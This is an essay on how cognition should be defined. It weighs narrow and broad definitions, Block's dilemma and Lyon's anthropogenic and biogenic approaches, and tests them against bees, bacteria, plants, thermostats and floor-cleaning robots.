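
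Chittka is stricter about evidence than these examples may suggest. High-speed film has shown that honeybees can pass a test of spatial concepts by flying along a fixed path and inspecting parts of the pattern one at a time, which makes the task much simpler. He therefore wants researchers to analyse how an animal solves a problem before they call the solution cognitive.

This definition includes the bee and the human, and very likely the rook. Chittka means to exclude plants, but it isn't obvious that his definition does. Segundo-Ortin and Calvo describe *Lavatera cretica*, a plant of the mallow family whose leaves turn during the night to face the coming sunrise. The leaves keep doing this for some days when they have no sun to follow, so they aren't guided by the light falling on them at the time.

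Adams had already discussed this case, arguing that the leaves' turning is cognitive only if it involves representations of the future, which he doubts plants have. Segundo-Ortin and Calvo object that he confuses whether the plant anticipates the sunrise with what mechanism explains it. They have a point about anticipation. But if an internal clock were enough to turn the leaves, "offline" activity would be a much lower standard than Chittka intended, and he would need to say what else he requires.

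Webb's proposal is more definite about mechanism. She would reserve "cognition" for cases such as an animal acting towards a goal it can't currently perceive, and she doesn't think complicated behaviour is enough. The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg imagined small vehicles with a sensor and a motor on each side, wired together so that they steer towards or away from things. A few more connections can make such a vehicle look thoughtful, although it is only reacting.

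She explains what more is needed using a distinction from artificial intelligence. An agent under model-free control stores a value for each action in each situation, based on how well that action has worked before, and picks the action with the highest value. An agent under model-based control stores what each action leads to, and looks ahead through possible sequences of actions to find one that reaches its goal.

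In a made-up example, a rat comes to a fork in a maze, where the left turn leads to a room with eight food pellets and the right turn to a room with three. After some practice, a model-free rat has stored a value of 8 for turning left and 3 for turning right, so it turns left. A model-based rat has stored where each turn leads and how much food is in each room. It works out that left leads to eight pellets and also turns left, so an observer could not tell the two rats apart.

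Then the experimenter empties the left-hand room and lowers each rat into it through the roof to show it that the food is gone. Back at the fork, the model-free rat still has a value of 8 for turning left, because it hasn't made that turn since the food disappeared. It turns left and finds nothing. If it moves its stored value halfway towards what it finds each time, the 8 falls to 4 after one wasted trip and to 2 after a second. Since 2 is less than 3, it turns right on its third visit. The model-based rat looks ahead, sees that turning left now leads to an empty room, and turns right the first time.

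The model-based rat can adapt faster, but it must store and use more information. Webb thinks this is where we can start to say that an animal knows what it is doing. She concludes, "Cognition is the ability to use a model".

This standard excludes the bacterium and probably also a slime mould growing towards food it can sense. A bee that sets off for flowers it can't see meets Webb's requirement about goals, though it is harder to show that the bee compares alternatives in advance. The rooks with the stones are a poor test because they could see the worm the whole time. A rook returning to food it had hidden would be a better test.

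Webb's definition includes one of the floor-cleaning robots and excludes the other. The one that turns when it bumps into something has no model, while the one that builds a map and plans a route over it uses a model to choose what to do. Webb's examples are mostly about animals, but her final formula doesn't require life. A narrow definition can therefore exclude most living things and still include some robots.

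### The case for a narrow definition

These proposals disagree a good deal about bees and robots, but the best reason for wanting any of them is that "cognition" is far too broad to be useful if it covers every kind of information processing. Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, list DVD players, tape recorders, caller ID systems and inkjet printers as devices that process information. None of them can recognise faces over a range of conditions or drive a car, but human brains can. Adams and Aizawa think this is because brains process information differently, and they want "cognition" to refer to that kind of processing.

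The strongest consideration for narrow definitions seems to me to be that we already have the phrase "information processing". If "cognition" meant the same thing, we would have two names for what a printer does and would need a new one for what a person does when she plans a holiday. Lee, in *What is cognitive about plant cognition*, describes a similar worry that people who call plants, slime moulds and bacteria cognitive are misapplying the term or changing the subject.

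The argument shows that it would be useful for a definition of cognition to exclude printers, but not that the definition should require concepts, as Bayne's does, or even models, as Webb's does.

### Below the line

Wherever it draws the line, a narrow definition doesn't distinguish between the systems below it, though they can differ a good deal. Sims describes strains of wild yeast that live on glucose when they can get it. When glucose levels begin to fall, they start preparing to digest another sugar, galactose, before the glucose has run out. The preparation uses energy and helps only if the shortage comes. Adams's garage door makes no such preparation, but under his criterion both the yeast and the door simply lack cognition.

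The problem is worse for anyone interested in evolution. If the ability to plan evolved gradually, some ancestors of planning animals had only part of it. A definition that requires the whole ability groups them with creatures that had none of it, which makes planning look as though it evolved all at once. Danón's four grades partly fix this by showing how a demanding ability can come in degrees. But her lowest grade already requires concepts, so her scale can compare a bee with an ape but not a bacterium with a slime mould.

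Defenders of narrow definitions can reasonably reply that scientists can study these differences under other names. A biologist can describe exactly how a bacterium responds to chemicals without using the word "cognition". Shadlen takes a similar approach within neuroscience. He thinks researchers can study the elements of cognition, such as flexibility and freedom from the demands of the moment, in simple organisms doing tasks that "need not qualify as cognitive in their own right". He says they should choose animals that can help explain the mechanism. This suits his aim of understanding and eventually treating human disorders, but that aim gives him less reason to care how a bacterium differs from a slime mould if the difference has no bearing on people.

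Colaço thinks the name matters more than this reply suggests. He says people who call plants cognitive are often offering a hypothesis about what cognition might be, which leads them to compare things nobody would otherwise have compared. He mentions a study of how French beans move with and without a support to climb. He argues that such work can be valuable even if it ends up persuading everyone that plants aren't cognitive.

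Colaço may be right that the word encourages such comparisons, but it doesn't seem necessary for making them. By his own account, researchers have studied electrical signalling in plants since at least the time of Alexander von Humboldt, who died in 1859. In the 1970s they reported that some plants produce electrical spikes at rates like those in animals, and they didn't need to call the plants cognitive to notice this.

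## What do broad definitions let in, and is it wrong to admit robots?

The best-known broad definition of cognition comes from a textbook about people, Neisser (1967). Its chapters follow information from the sense organs, through a series of transformations, to its use in memory and thought. Neisser's definition follows the same order, counting as cognition every process in which sensory input is "transformed, reduced, elaborated, stored, recovered, and used". He added that these processes can also occur without relevant sensory stimulation, as in mental images and hallucinations. He regarded sensation, recall, problem-solving and thinking as hypothetical stages or aspects of cognition.

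Ulric Neisser called his definition of cognition "sweeping" and concluded that "cognition is involved in everything a human being might possibly do". He still regarded cognitive psychology as one point of view among several, not as the whole of psychology. A cognitive psychologist explains a man's action by starting from what he saw, remembered or believed, while a "dynamic" psychologist can study the same action by starting from his goals, needs or instincts. Neisser was considering only people, so he didn't need to say whether a machine could meet the definition.

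The word "input" suggests that some machines would. Palmer and Kimchi (1986) trace the intuitive appeal of the information-processing approach to an analogy between mental activity and a program running on a computer. Anyone who describes the mind in terms borrowed from computers should expect the description to fit some computers. Neisser was an unlikely person to do this. Costall (2023), in *Cognition*, points out that he had already published a penetrating critique of the computer analogy. (Costall, who had to read the textbook as a student in North Wales, remains puzzled that the same man wrote something so boring.)

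Within a decade Neisser had changed direction. The Association for Psychological Science's *Remembering the Father of Cognitive Psychology* describes his disenchantment with information-processing theories, reaction-time studies and simplistic laboratory research. His *Cognition and reality* (1976) treated cognitive processes as skilled, continuing interactions with the environment, and spoofed his own earlier flow diagrams. Scaruffi's *Ulric Neisser* (2006) summarises his later definition of cognition as the skill of dealing with knowledge.

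This definition may not exclude robots. A floor-cleaning robot constantly interacts with its surroundings, since each movement changes what its sensors register and the new readings change its next movement. Whether the interaction is skilled, and whether the robot deals with knowledge, depends on what "skilled" and "knowledge" mean, which is as disputed as the meaning of "cognition".

### Animals, brains or anything at all

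Other broad definitions differ in whether they specify what kinds of things have cognition. Sara Shettleworth, who studies animal behaviour, defines it as the mechanisms that let animals "acquire, process, store and act upon information" from their surroundings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Methods in Comparative Cognition* adopts this as a broad characterisation of its subject. Taken literally, the definition excludes robots, plants and bacteria because it covers only animals.

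But Shettleworth was writing a book about animals, so the word "animals" in her definition may only state her topic. A field guide to British birds might define migration as the seasonal movement of birds from one region to another. That wouldn't imply that wildebeest don't migrate. If "animals" is meant as a real condition, it needs a justification, and the rest of the definition doesn't give one. The same is true of "brain" in a definition by Krippendorff, which the Principia Cybernetica Web's *Cognition* reproduces. It says the term now covers all the information-processing activities of the brain, including motor control. The word "brain" admits a bee but excludes a slime mould and a robot.

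Richard Byrne's definition in Bayne and colleagues covers all activities concerned with acquiring, storing, retrieving and processing information, whoever or whatever carries them out. Unlike Shettleworth's definition, it doesn't mention acting on the information. A digital camera takes in information through its lens, compresses it, stores it and retrieves it on request, so it fits Byrne's wording as well as a robot does.

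This probably wouldn't worry Byrne, who thinks of cognition as an approach to explaining behaviour. He says that asking whether a behaviour "is" cognitive or learned is like asking whether apples fall because of Newtonian or quantum mechanics. He would rather ask what information an animal represents, such as whether it can tell that some of its companions are familiar, tell the familiar ones apart, and remember how each has treated it. He recommends this approach for all species and doesn't mention machines, but similar questions make sense for a floor-cleaning robot. An engineer can ask whether it registers a chair, distinguishes the chair from a wall, and allows for somebody having moved the chair since yesterday.

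Psychologists had noticed before Neisser's book that "cognition" could name either a set of processes or an approach. According to Costall, Robert Leeper raised the issue in a 1951 handbook, then defined cognitive processes as the means by which an individual represents things and uses the representations to guide behaviour. Costall thinks this definition can be read either way. It would be limited to activities in which people plainly represent things, such as planning and classifying, if it named a field, but it has no limit in principle if it names an approach. Neisser's remarks about points of view suggest that he also had an approach in mind. When Dodig-Crnkovic objects that Neisser's definition includes robots, she treats it as a test for membership of a class, which he may not have intended.

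Still, many people do want such a test, and it is worth seeing how his definition performs as one.

### Six verbs and three machines

Suppose a floor-cleaning robot measures distances with a spinning laser. A pulse of light comes back from a wall after 20 nanoseconds. Light travels about 6 metres in that time, there and back, so the wall is about 3 metres away. The robot then transforms its input by combining this distance with its own position and heading to get a point on a floor plan.

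The robot takes 108,000 readings a minute, far more than it needs to keep. It reduces them by dividing the floor into squares 5 centimetres across, or 8,000 squares in a room of 4 metres by 5, and recording only whether each one is empty, blocked or still unknown. "Elaborated" is the hardest of the six verbs to define. If it means adding something that the senses didn't supply, the robot does this when it treats a row of blocked squares with a small gap as an unbroken wall.

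The robot stores the map when it returns to its charger. The next morning it recovers the map, compares it with new readings to locate itself, and uses it to plan a route. It can plan a route through the kitchen while still in the hall, so it does some processing in the absence of the relevant stimulation. Dodig-Crnkovic was right that Neisser's wording includes robots, or at least robots like this one.

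A thermostat does less. In an old mechanical one, a two-metal strip bends as the room cools, until it closes a switch that turns on the heating. The device transforms temperature into a bend, reduces every temperature to "on" or "off", and uses the result. Suppose it switches the heating on at 18 degrees and off at 20. At 19 degrees, the heating will be on if the room has been warming up and off if it has been cooling down. The position of the switch therefore preserves one fact about the past, namely which limit the room reached last. A generous reader could call this storing and recovering.

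The third machine is one of Braitenberg's simplest steering vehicles. Suppose it has two light sensors, and a lamp ahead and to the left gives readings of 6 on the left and 4 on the right. If each sensor drives the wheel on its own side, the left wheel turns faster and the vehicle veers right, away from the lamp. If the wires cross, the right wheel turns faster and the vehicle veers left, towards the lamp. The vehicle transforms light into wheel speed, reduces the scene to two numbers and uses them to steer, but it stores nothing. In Webb's account, more complicated vehicles can also associate a new sensor with an existing response, so they would store something.

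| | Transforms | Reduces | Elaborates | Stores | Recovers | Uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mapping robot | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Thermostat | yes | yes | no | one fact | one fact | yes |
| Simple vehicle | yes | yes | no | no | no | yes |

Only the mapping robot qualifies as cognitive if a system has to do all six things. A definition that accepts any one of them admits all three machines, along with the camera and a great many other household objects.

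Neisser's wording doesn't settle which rule to use, because it defines cognitive processes, not cognitive systems. Recalling a telephone number is cognition because it recovers information, even if it doesn't reduce any, so one verb is enough for a process. That leaves open how many of these processes a system needs, a question that doesn't come up with people because they do all six.

Some definitions draw the line somewhere in between. Costall reports that the psychologist Donald Hebb could find only one meaning for "cognitive", a reference to features of behaviour that don't fit a stimulus-response formula. The simple vehicle fits that formula, since its movement depends only on the light reaching it. The mapping robot doesn't fit the formula, because identical readings can send it in different directions depending on its map. Unfortunately, the thermostat doesn't quite fit either, because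 it can respond to 19 degrees in two ways.

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines animal cognition much as Shettleworth does, but adds that a basic function of cognition is to let animals use information in a flexible, goal-directed way. Requiring flexibility would probably rule out the thermostat, but would less easily rule out a robot that finds another route to its charger when someone shuts a door.

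One could also object that these machines have sensors but no senses, and so receive no "sensory input". This would exclude all three, but the exclusion would depend entirely on the word "sensory", and whether a machine can have senses is about as unclear as whether it can have cognition.

### Trivial, uninformative and misleading

One objection to broad definitions is that they make the word "cognition" trivial. Green (1996) found 199 works under "cognition" in the index of *Psychological Abstracts* for 1927 to 1960, about as many as under "sports". By the 1980s the word had spread throughout psychology. Costall quotes William Kessen's complaint that friendship had become social cognition and emotion a form of problem-solving, and that cognition had grown from a feeble infant into "an apparently insatiable giant". Costall recommends forgetting the word and finding better ones.

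Green thinks psychologists lost a useful distinction. Early in the twentieth century, philosophers of ethics used "cognitive" for statements that are either true or false. Philosophers of mind in the 1950s and 1960s adopted it for states like beliefs, which can be true or false, and desires, which can be satisfied or not. They meant to leave out experiences like the sweetness of a ripe apple. Many psychologists then began using "cognitive" for almost anything mental.

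Returning to the strict sense of "cognitive" wouldn't obviously exclude machines, though. Green stresses that the term was never inherently psychological. The robot's map can be wrong, for instance if somebody has moved the sofa, while the taste of an apple is neither true nor false. If the test is whether something can be true or false, the map has a better claim to be cognitive than the taste does.

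The charge of triviality also combines two complaints. One is that Neisser's definition doesn't distinguish among the things psychologists study, since it covers all of them. The word "alive" doesn't distinguish among the animals in a zoo either, but it is still useful. The other complaint is that the definition excludes nothing at all, but even on the most generous reading it excludes rocks and teacups.

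A few definitions come close to covering everything. *Unification of Mind and Matter through Hierarchical Extension of Cognition* calls any entity that changes its state in relation to external states a "cognizer". A thermostat meets that condition, and so does a puddle that freezes overnight. The paper distinguishes physical, chemical and "semiotic" cognition, and attributes awareness only to the semiotic kind, in which internal states stand for external ones. It's hard to see why the thermostat belongs below the semiotic level, since the bend in its metal strip stands for the room's temperature well enough to control the heating. The paper treats semiotic cognition as something that living systems developed, which may be why it places the thermostat lower.

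Critics also complain that a broad definition doesn't show how a thermostat differs from a person. This is true if the definition is used only to give a yes or no answer, but the objection is weaker when Neisser's six verbs are applied separately, because they give a different result for each of the three machines in the table. Most of that information is lost if we report only that all three are cognitive.

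Chittka objects to how researchers use broad definitions of cognition. Claims of cognition in plants and ant colonies are correct under an all-inclusive definition, but he complains that they also hint at thinking. He says they are fashionable and interest the editors of prestigious journals. His example of an all-inclusive definition is an earlier version of Shettleworth's. That is a little unfair to her, because her definition mentions only animals, so researchers would have to remove that restriction before using it to support a claim about plants.

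His complaint is a good reason to be careful with broad definitions, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. Readers make a mistake when they move from one sense of "cognition" to another. They don't do this with computer "memory" because they know the technical sense of that word, but they don't yet know a technical sense of "cognition". Until they do, authors could use labels like Cecilia Heyes's "L-cognition" for the liberal sense and "C-cognition" for the conservative one.

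### Block's dilemma

The difficulty of including neither too much nor too little isn't peculiar to cognition. The philosopher Ned Block found it in theories of the mind generally. In a chapter that first appeared in 1978, Block, in *Troubles with Functionalism*, called a theory "chauvinist" if it withholds mental properties from systems that have them, and accused a theory of "liberalism" if it ascribes them to things that don't. (Heyes calls herself a cognition liberal, but she means a position she holds, whereas Block means a mistake.)

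Block's main target was functionalism, which identifies mental states by what they do, not by what they are made of. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares them to mousetraps, which people can make from almost any material. Block's example is a machine that sells Coke for ten cents and has two states. In the first state, a dime gets a Coke, and a nickel gets nothing but moves the machine to the second state. In the second state, a nickel gets a Coke, a dime gets a Coke and a nickel in change, and either coin returns the machine to the first state. These rules fully define the two states, so the machine could be made of gears or microchips. Functionalists don't claim that the machine wants anything, but in the simplest version of their theory, a mind is a system with a far more complicated set of states defined in the same way.

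Functionalism was attractive partly because the rival theory looked chauvinist. If pain is a particular state of the brain, a creature without a brain can't be in pain, however much it behaves as if it were. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some philosophers now dispute how exclusive that theory really is.)

Block argues that functionalists face the same problem when they describe a mind's inputs and outputs. If they describe them as nerve impulses, they exclude every machine. If they describe outputs as movements of arms and legs, they exclude snakes. If they only number the inputs and outputs, they include far too much. Block imagines a rich sheik who takes over Bolivia's economy and manipulates it until its credits, debits and growth rates are related to each other just as the sheik's mental states are. Under this version of functionalism, the economy would have a mind,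 and Block takes it as given that no economy has one.

Block also didn't think that a more careful physical description of inputs and outputs would help. He imagines someone so badly burned that they communicate best through their brain's electrical activity, thinking an exciting thought for a dot and a dull one for a dash. Other people might reply with electrical bursts that affect the brain directly. The brain is then part of the equipment for input and output. Functionalists already hold that no single physical description fits everything that could do a brain's job. If they are right, no such description will fit all inputs and outputs either. Block says this argument puts the burden of proof on functionalists but isn't conclusive.

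The definitions of cognition face the same two charges. Jennifer Mather's assumption that cognitive operations happen in a brain risks chauvinism. Neisser's definition risks liberalism because it doesn't specify what counts as sensory input or as using that input.

But Block was concerned with pain and experience as well as thought. In his most famous example, a humanlike body contains a crowd of little men who follow simple rules, and together they make the body behave like a particular person. It is hard to believe that the whole arrangement feels anything. Block concedes that if the rules come from a scientific psychology of people, the example casts doubt only on functional theories of experience, not on functional theories of cognitive states. Many people who resist calling a robot cognitive may do so because they are convinced it feels nothing. But cognition can occur without experience,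 so even a correct belief that the robot feels nothing doesn't show that it lacks cognition.

### Is it a mistake to admit robots?

A definition is too liberal, in Block's sense, only if it includes things that lack cognition. So Dodig-Crnkovic's objection that Neisser's definition includes robots works only if robots lack cognition, and she doesn't argue that they do. The objection also fits poorly with her hope, in the same paragraph, that building cognitive robots will teach us "what cognition might be". Someone who hopes to learn what cognition is by building it can't assume in advance that nothing built so far has it. She could reply that she meant only the robots of 2014, but then she would need to say what they lacked.

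Everyday usage is a poor source for the premise that robots are not cognitive, since ordinary speakers disagree about robots. A rival definition of cognition could supply the premise, but then the objection amounts to a conflict between two definitions. Block faced this problem in considering a "universal psychology" covering every creature with a mind. An existing theory of mind could be used to decide which creatures have minds, but the decision would be no better justified than the theory. He observed that other sciences start with a tentative list based on intuition and look for generalisations that hold for most of the things on it. Under this approach, the premise about robots is an assumption that research could overturn, much as zoologists overturned the assumption that whales are fish.

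Someone might exclude robots because of what they are made of. This is reasonable for a kind of thing defined by its material, such as gold, which a lookalike metal can't be. It isn't reasonable for a kind defined by what it does, such as a mousetrap, which can be plastic or wooden. Neisser's verbs describe what a process does, so on his definition cognition is of the second kind. A critic who thinks cognition depends on material has to argue for that.

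Dodig-Crnkovic asks whether cognition requires molecular computation, meaning information processing by chemical reactions. She answers that the chemical processes by which living things produce and maintain themselves are essential to both bacteria and the human nervous system. That shows that organisms depend on this chemistry for their cognition. But birds depend on muscles to fly, and aeroplanes fly without them. To exclude robots, she would also have to show that the chemistry contributes something to cognition that nothing else could, as people who define cognition as requiring life try to do.

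Some reasons for excluding robots don't depend on what they are made of. For example, Adams and Aizawa require cognition to involve meaning that nobody assigned, and the robot's map probably fails this condition. Whether or not the condition is right, it at least identifies something that a person has and the robot lacks.

Even if a definition is right to include robots, it could still be bad because it fails to rank the things it includes. The usual reply is that cognition comes in degrees. Bence Ölveczky describes a spectrum from whisking away a fly to making a pivotal chess move, and Dodig-Crnkovic writes of degrees of complexity. If this is right, admitting the thermostat at the very bottom does little harm, just as including feathers doesn't make the concept of mass too broad.

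Unlike mass, however, cognition has no agreed scale, and Ölveczky's two examples don't provide one. Computers play chess better than any human, so ranking systems by the hardest task they can do would put a chess program above every animal, even though it can't whisk away a fly.

Chittka suggests measuring the processing instead. If "cognition" is to mean something more complex than associative learning, he says, researchers might try to show that cognitive operations need more processing stages in sequence. He expects that the results may be surprising, because the circuits that bees use for simple associative learning can also solve the problem of responding to either of two signals but not to both together, and an artificial network of only four neurons can estimate how many items are in front of it. Stages would be harder to count fairly in machines, since a robot's software may take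 thousands of steps to do something that a bee's brain does in a few.

A more modest option is to keep Neisser's verbs separate and ask how much of each a system does. The robot may store the layout of a room more precisely than a bee stores the layout of a meadow. But the bee does more with what it stores, since it can find food, get home and direct other bees to the flowers, while the robot cleans the floor and returns to its charger. To say which has more cognition, we would have to weigh precision against variety of use.

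## What is Lyon's distinction between anthropogenic and biogenic approaches?

Pamela Lyon, of the University of Adelaide, names two starting points for studying cognition. Researchers who take the anthropogenic approach start with human cognition and work "down" to a more general concept, while those who take the biogenic approach start with the principles of biology and work "up" to the human case. Where an inquiry starts doesn't determine how much its results cover. Neisser set out to write about people, but his definition of cognition also fits some robots.

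Lyon first drew the distinction in 2004, in an article about the biologist Humberto Maturana, and set it out at length in *The biogenic approach to cognition* (2006). Both words already existed. Ecologists call plants anthropogenic if people introduced them, and geologists call limestone biogenic because it formed from the remains of living things. In each case the ending "-genic" refers to an origin. (Lyon thanks a colleague for suggesting that she find new terms, and her husband for finding them.)

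She then developed the distinction with the philosopher Fred Keijzer. In *The Human Stain* (2007), they describe the choice between the two approaches as "a strategic calculation, not an ontological preference or belief". Two researchers could agree on which beings have cognition and still disagree about where to begin studying it.

They favour the biogenic approach, but they present a good case for the anthropogenic one. Humans are the only example of cognition that everyone accepts, and the one we know best. People invented words like "memory" and "perception" to make sense of their own experience, and they recognise memory in a dog because it resembles their own. Someone who starts from humans for these reasons can still expect human cognition to turn out to be unusual.

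The case for starting with biology is that all the cognition anyone is sure of occurs in organisms and helps them survive and reproduce. A biogenic researcher doesn't use people as the benchmark for cognition in everything else, but still needs evidence about them, since a theory of cognition that couldn't explain human thought would have failed.

Research can use biology and still be anthropogenic. *On the significance of biogenic approach in comparative cognition* (Matsui and Hata, 2025) gives cognitive neuroscience as an example. Neuroscientists who look for the brain activity behind attention are doing biology, but the concept of attention comes from human psychology.

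### Two pairs of examples

Lyon and Keijzer's main example of the anthropogenic approach is Descartes, who started from the human mind, investigated it by introspection, and asserted a radical break between people and the rest of nature. His starting point and method are enough to classify him this way. The asserted break is an awkward reason to do so, because it is a belief about which beings think, and Lyon and Keijzer have just said that the distinction isn't about such beliefs.

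They trace the biogenic approach back to Aristotle, though they admit he may not be its clearest representative. He opened *De Anima* by complaining that earlier investigators had studied *psuche* only in humans. (The word is usually translated as "soul", but Aristotle's term covers being alive as well as having a mind.) He first explained living things by their functional organisation, meaning the way their parts interact, and then explained what is special about people. He thought humans can reason about alternatives and overcome their desires largely because they live in societies, which demand both.

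The second pair, Wilhelm Wundt and William James, worked when psychology was becoming a science. Wundt studied immediate human experience by having people report what they noticed as a light changed in brightness or a sound in volume. He neither ran nor sponsored experiments on animals, but many of the general laws he found also apply to other species.

Wundt started from people and found laws that also cover animals. James used introspection too, as in his famous description of the effort of getting out of bed on a cold morning, but he took his general criterion of mind, "the pursuance of future ends and the choice of means for their attainment", from zoology. As worded, the criterion doesn't require life, so it may also cover machines. A floor-cleaning robot that plans a new route to its charger when someone shuts a door arguably meets it, if a robot can have ends at all.

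### Neither "human-only" nor "all life"

According to Lyon and Keijzer, an anthropogenic approach need not limit cognition to humans, and a biogenic approach need not extend it to all living things. An anthropogenic researcher, they write, could have no view about where cognition arose in evolution, or even about whether it occurs only in living things. She could work in artificial intelligence or be a panpsychist, someone who thinks that mind is found throughout nature, perhaps even in particles. But they wonder how many anthropogenic researchers are so open-minded in practice.

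Sims describes a more recent case, contrasting the philosopher Tyler Burge with Paco Calvo and colleagues. Burge holds that a perception must be able to be accurate or inaccurate, a standard he takes from a science of perception based largely on humans. He doesn't define perception by what it contributes to survival, so his starting point is anthropogenic. Yet he concludes, speculatively, that spiders and their relatives perceive. Calvo and colleagues ask what pressures a plant faces in its surroundings and treat perception as part of how it copes with them.

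A biogenic researcher could likewise conclude that few beings are cognitive. Lyon and Keijzer say that cognition may prove to be like respiration, which every organism needs to survive, or like song learning, which benefits only the bird lineages that have it. Lyon leans towards the first possibility, writing with Cheng in *Basal cognition* (2023) that cognition extends "arguably to all life". But they say only that growing evidence suggests this, and other biogenic researchers don't have to agree.

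Lyon and Keijzer also say that whether engineers could build a machine that imitates or has cognition "is beside the point" for the biogenic approach. This leaves open whether machines could have cognition.

Dodig-Crnkovic's 2014 summary blurs the distinction, because it contrasts Neisser's definition with the dictionary's by how much each includes. By Lyon's test, both are probably anthropogenic, since Neisser began with human psychology and the dictionary describes knowledge and understanding in terms people apply to themselves.

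*Cognition as Morphological/Morphogenetic Embodied Computation In Vivo* (2022) shows the confusion more plainly. It describes research by Lyon and others as a move "from an anthropocentric to a biocentric view of cognition". An anthropocentric view treats humans as the centre or standard, which Lyon and Keijzer say an anthropogenic approach needn't do. The 2022 paper also states that in the biogenic approach, cognition is an organism's ability to register information, get what it needs, remember significant experiences and act purposefully, and that a single cell can do all of these. A biogenic researcher might well reach this definition and the conclusion about cells, but neither follows from the choice to start from biology.

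### The ten principles

Lyon wanted biogenic researchers to have more than a general respect for biology. In 2006 she found that their theories clustered around two frameworks. In one, organisms are self-organising systems that use outside energy to stay orderly. In the other, autopoiesis, a living system continually produces its own components and boundary. She inferred ten principles from the two frameworks and called them the "family traits" of biogenic theories. *Slime mould* (2017), a paper about *Physarum polycephalum*, lists all ten.

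Two of them place cognition among the other products of evolution. Continuity means that complex cognitive abilities evolved from simpler ones. Interdependence means that the chemical pathways behind cognition are so closely linked to those behind other functions that the boundary between cognition and those functions depends largely on what one is trying to explain.

Another three describe what cognition does for an organism. It helps regulate the physical and chemical processes that make up the organism (control). It helps the organism exchange matter and energy with its surroundings, which it must do to stay alive (interaction). It also limits the damage from random disturbances (randomness reduction).

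The remaining five concern how an organism deals with particular circumstances. Selectivity means that it responds to some features of its surroundings and ignores others. Memory means that it retains information for at least some time. Valence means that things matter to it in different degrees, for good or ill. Normativity means that it assesses, more or less continuously, how its needs compare with its circumstances and whether its actions are working. Anticipation means that it is oriented towards what happens next.

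Lyon and Keijzer explain why organisms would need such abilities. An organism has to take in matter and energy and get rid of waste, so it must interact with its surroundings. Those surroundings keep changing, so it has to adjust. It can benefit from only some of what is around it, so it has to tell some conditions from others, which requires comparing what is happening now with what happened before.

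Suppose a bacterium is swimming through water with a sugar concentration of 12 units. That figure alone doesn't show whether the bacterium is heading the right way. If it has retained some trace of the 10 units it met a second ago, the rise can keep it swimming in the same direction, whereas a fall to 8 would make it tumble and set off in another. The comparison requires memory, and it is useful only because sugar is good for the bacterium. Continuing in the same direction helps only if the next stretch of water is likely to be better still, so the behaviour is also oriented towards the future.

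Lyon derived more principles after writing the 2006 paper, bringing the total to seventeen in her doctoral thesis, *The agent in the organism* (Lyon, 2006). Lyon and Keijzer's summary of the seventeen includes points missing from the ten, such as that organisms distinguish what belongs inside their boundary from what doesn't.

The principles are supposed to limit which theories of cognition a biogenic researcher can propose. For example, psychologists have traditionally separated cognition from emotion and motivation. Lyon and Keijzer say that the principles give no obvious reason to do so, since an organism that tells conditions apart also values them differently. A theorist who treats reasoning as the processing of neutral facts, with preferences added afterwards, would therefore have to justify that separation. A theorist would also have to justify ignoring what the process is made of,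 because in biology explaining a function includes finding its material mechanism.

These limits are fairly loose, as Lyon and Keijzer acknowledge. *Slime mould* says that new capabilities may appear as complexity increases, so continuity may not rule out an ability with no simpler forerunner. The principles also don't obviously separate cognition from the other processes that keep an organism alive. Digestion, for instance, is selective and serves the organism's needs.

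Using Lyon's ten principles to test machines for cognition would be a mistake, because she inferred them from theories about organisms and they presuppose an organism. A floor-cleaning robot, for example, has memory and selects what to respond to, but it fails the principle on control because it has no processes that make up an organism. A machine's failure to meet all ten principles therefore wouldn't tell us whether it has cognition.

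### Was cognitivism based on people?

Lyon and Keijzer mainly argue against cognitivism, the theory that cognition is much like what a digital computer does. In the strong version they criticise, a mind holds symbols that stand for things and combines them by formal rules, somewhat as we combine words by the rules of grammar. The theory dominated cognitive science until its critics gained ground in the mid-1980s.

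Calling cognitivism anthropogenic seems odd, because many of its defenders were functionalists, and a theory that allows minds made of silicon hardly seems biased towards people.

Lyon and Keijzer reply by tracing where cognitivists got their ideas. When Alan Turing described his abstract computing machine in 1936, "computers" were still people who did long calculations by following set procedures, and his machine was an idealised version of what they did. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts then modelled neurons as logic gates, and McCulloch originally thought of the symbols these gates processed as elements of sentences. Researchers tested early artificial intelligence programs on human tasks, such as translating, understanding a story or ordering food in a restaurant. Even the philosophers who defended functionalism usually wrote about human states, such as pain, belief and desire.

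So cognitivists were neutral about what kind of physical system could carry out a mental process, but they modelled the process on human cognition.

Turing's machine clearly had a human model, but Claude Shannon's theory of communication is a weaker example of anthropogenic thinking. Lyon and Keijzer call it anthropogenic because Shannon was working on telephones and similar systems, though they accept that life scientists now use its vocabulary everywhere. The history shows that cognitivists started from people, but not that this led them astray, because a concept can outgrow its origins. James Watt based horsepower on horses, and it works for lorries too.

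Lyon and Keijzer compare starting the study of cognition from humans to using the Gram stain, which some bacteria retain and others don't because their cell walls differ. The stain revolutionised microbiology, but it also encouraged researchers to believe in a great natural division between two kinds of bacteria. Later evidence showed that the two kinds have much more in common than the stain suggested. In the same way, Lyon and Keijzer argue, starting from humans makes reasoning and language stand out and leaves in the background what they call basic behaviour, such as moving over the ground and using the senses to start, steer and stop an action.

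They have some evidence of neglect. Early in the twentieth century, leading psychologists thought that studying amoebae was a legitimate way to learn about the mind, but the cognitivists largely rejected such work. They often used the *Sphex* wasp as an excuse, because it supposedly repeats the same routine mindlessly whenever an experimenter interferes as it stocks its burrow. Daniel Dennett popularised the story among philosophers. It goes back to observations that Henri Fabre published in 1879, but later experiments found the wasp's behaviour more complicated and harder to interpret.

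The roboticist Rodney Brooks reached a similar view through engineering. He argued that most of evolutionary time went into developing creatures that could move around and sense a changing environment, so those abilities were probably the hard part of intelligence.

This is a good argument for studying basic behaviour, but a cognitivist could accept it and still hold that basic behaviour is a foundation for cognition rather than a form of it.

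### Is biology the better guide?

Lyon and Keijzer argue for the biogenic approach by comparing cognitive psychology with the rest of the life sciences. Biologists learned a great deal about human genetics, development and disease by studying bacteria, yeast, fruit flies and frogs. Cognitive psychologists mostly started with human intelligence, which is one of the most complicated cases. If cognition is a biological function like circulation, its general outline may be easier to see in simpler creatures. Leech and human hearts have different origins and little structure in common, but both pump blood.

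Lyon and Keijzer add that anthropogenic theorists are too free to rely on intuition. People who look inward easily come to believe that mind and body are separate substances, or that a little man in the head reads the mind's representations. Lyon and Keijzer think nobody would arrive at either idea by starting from biology.

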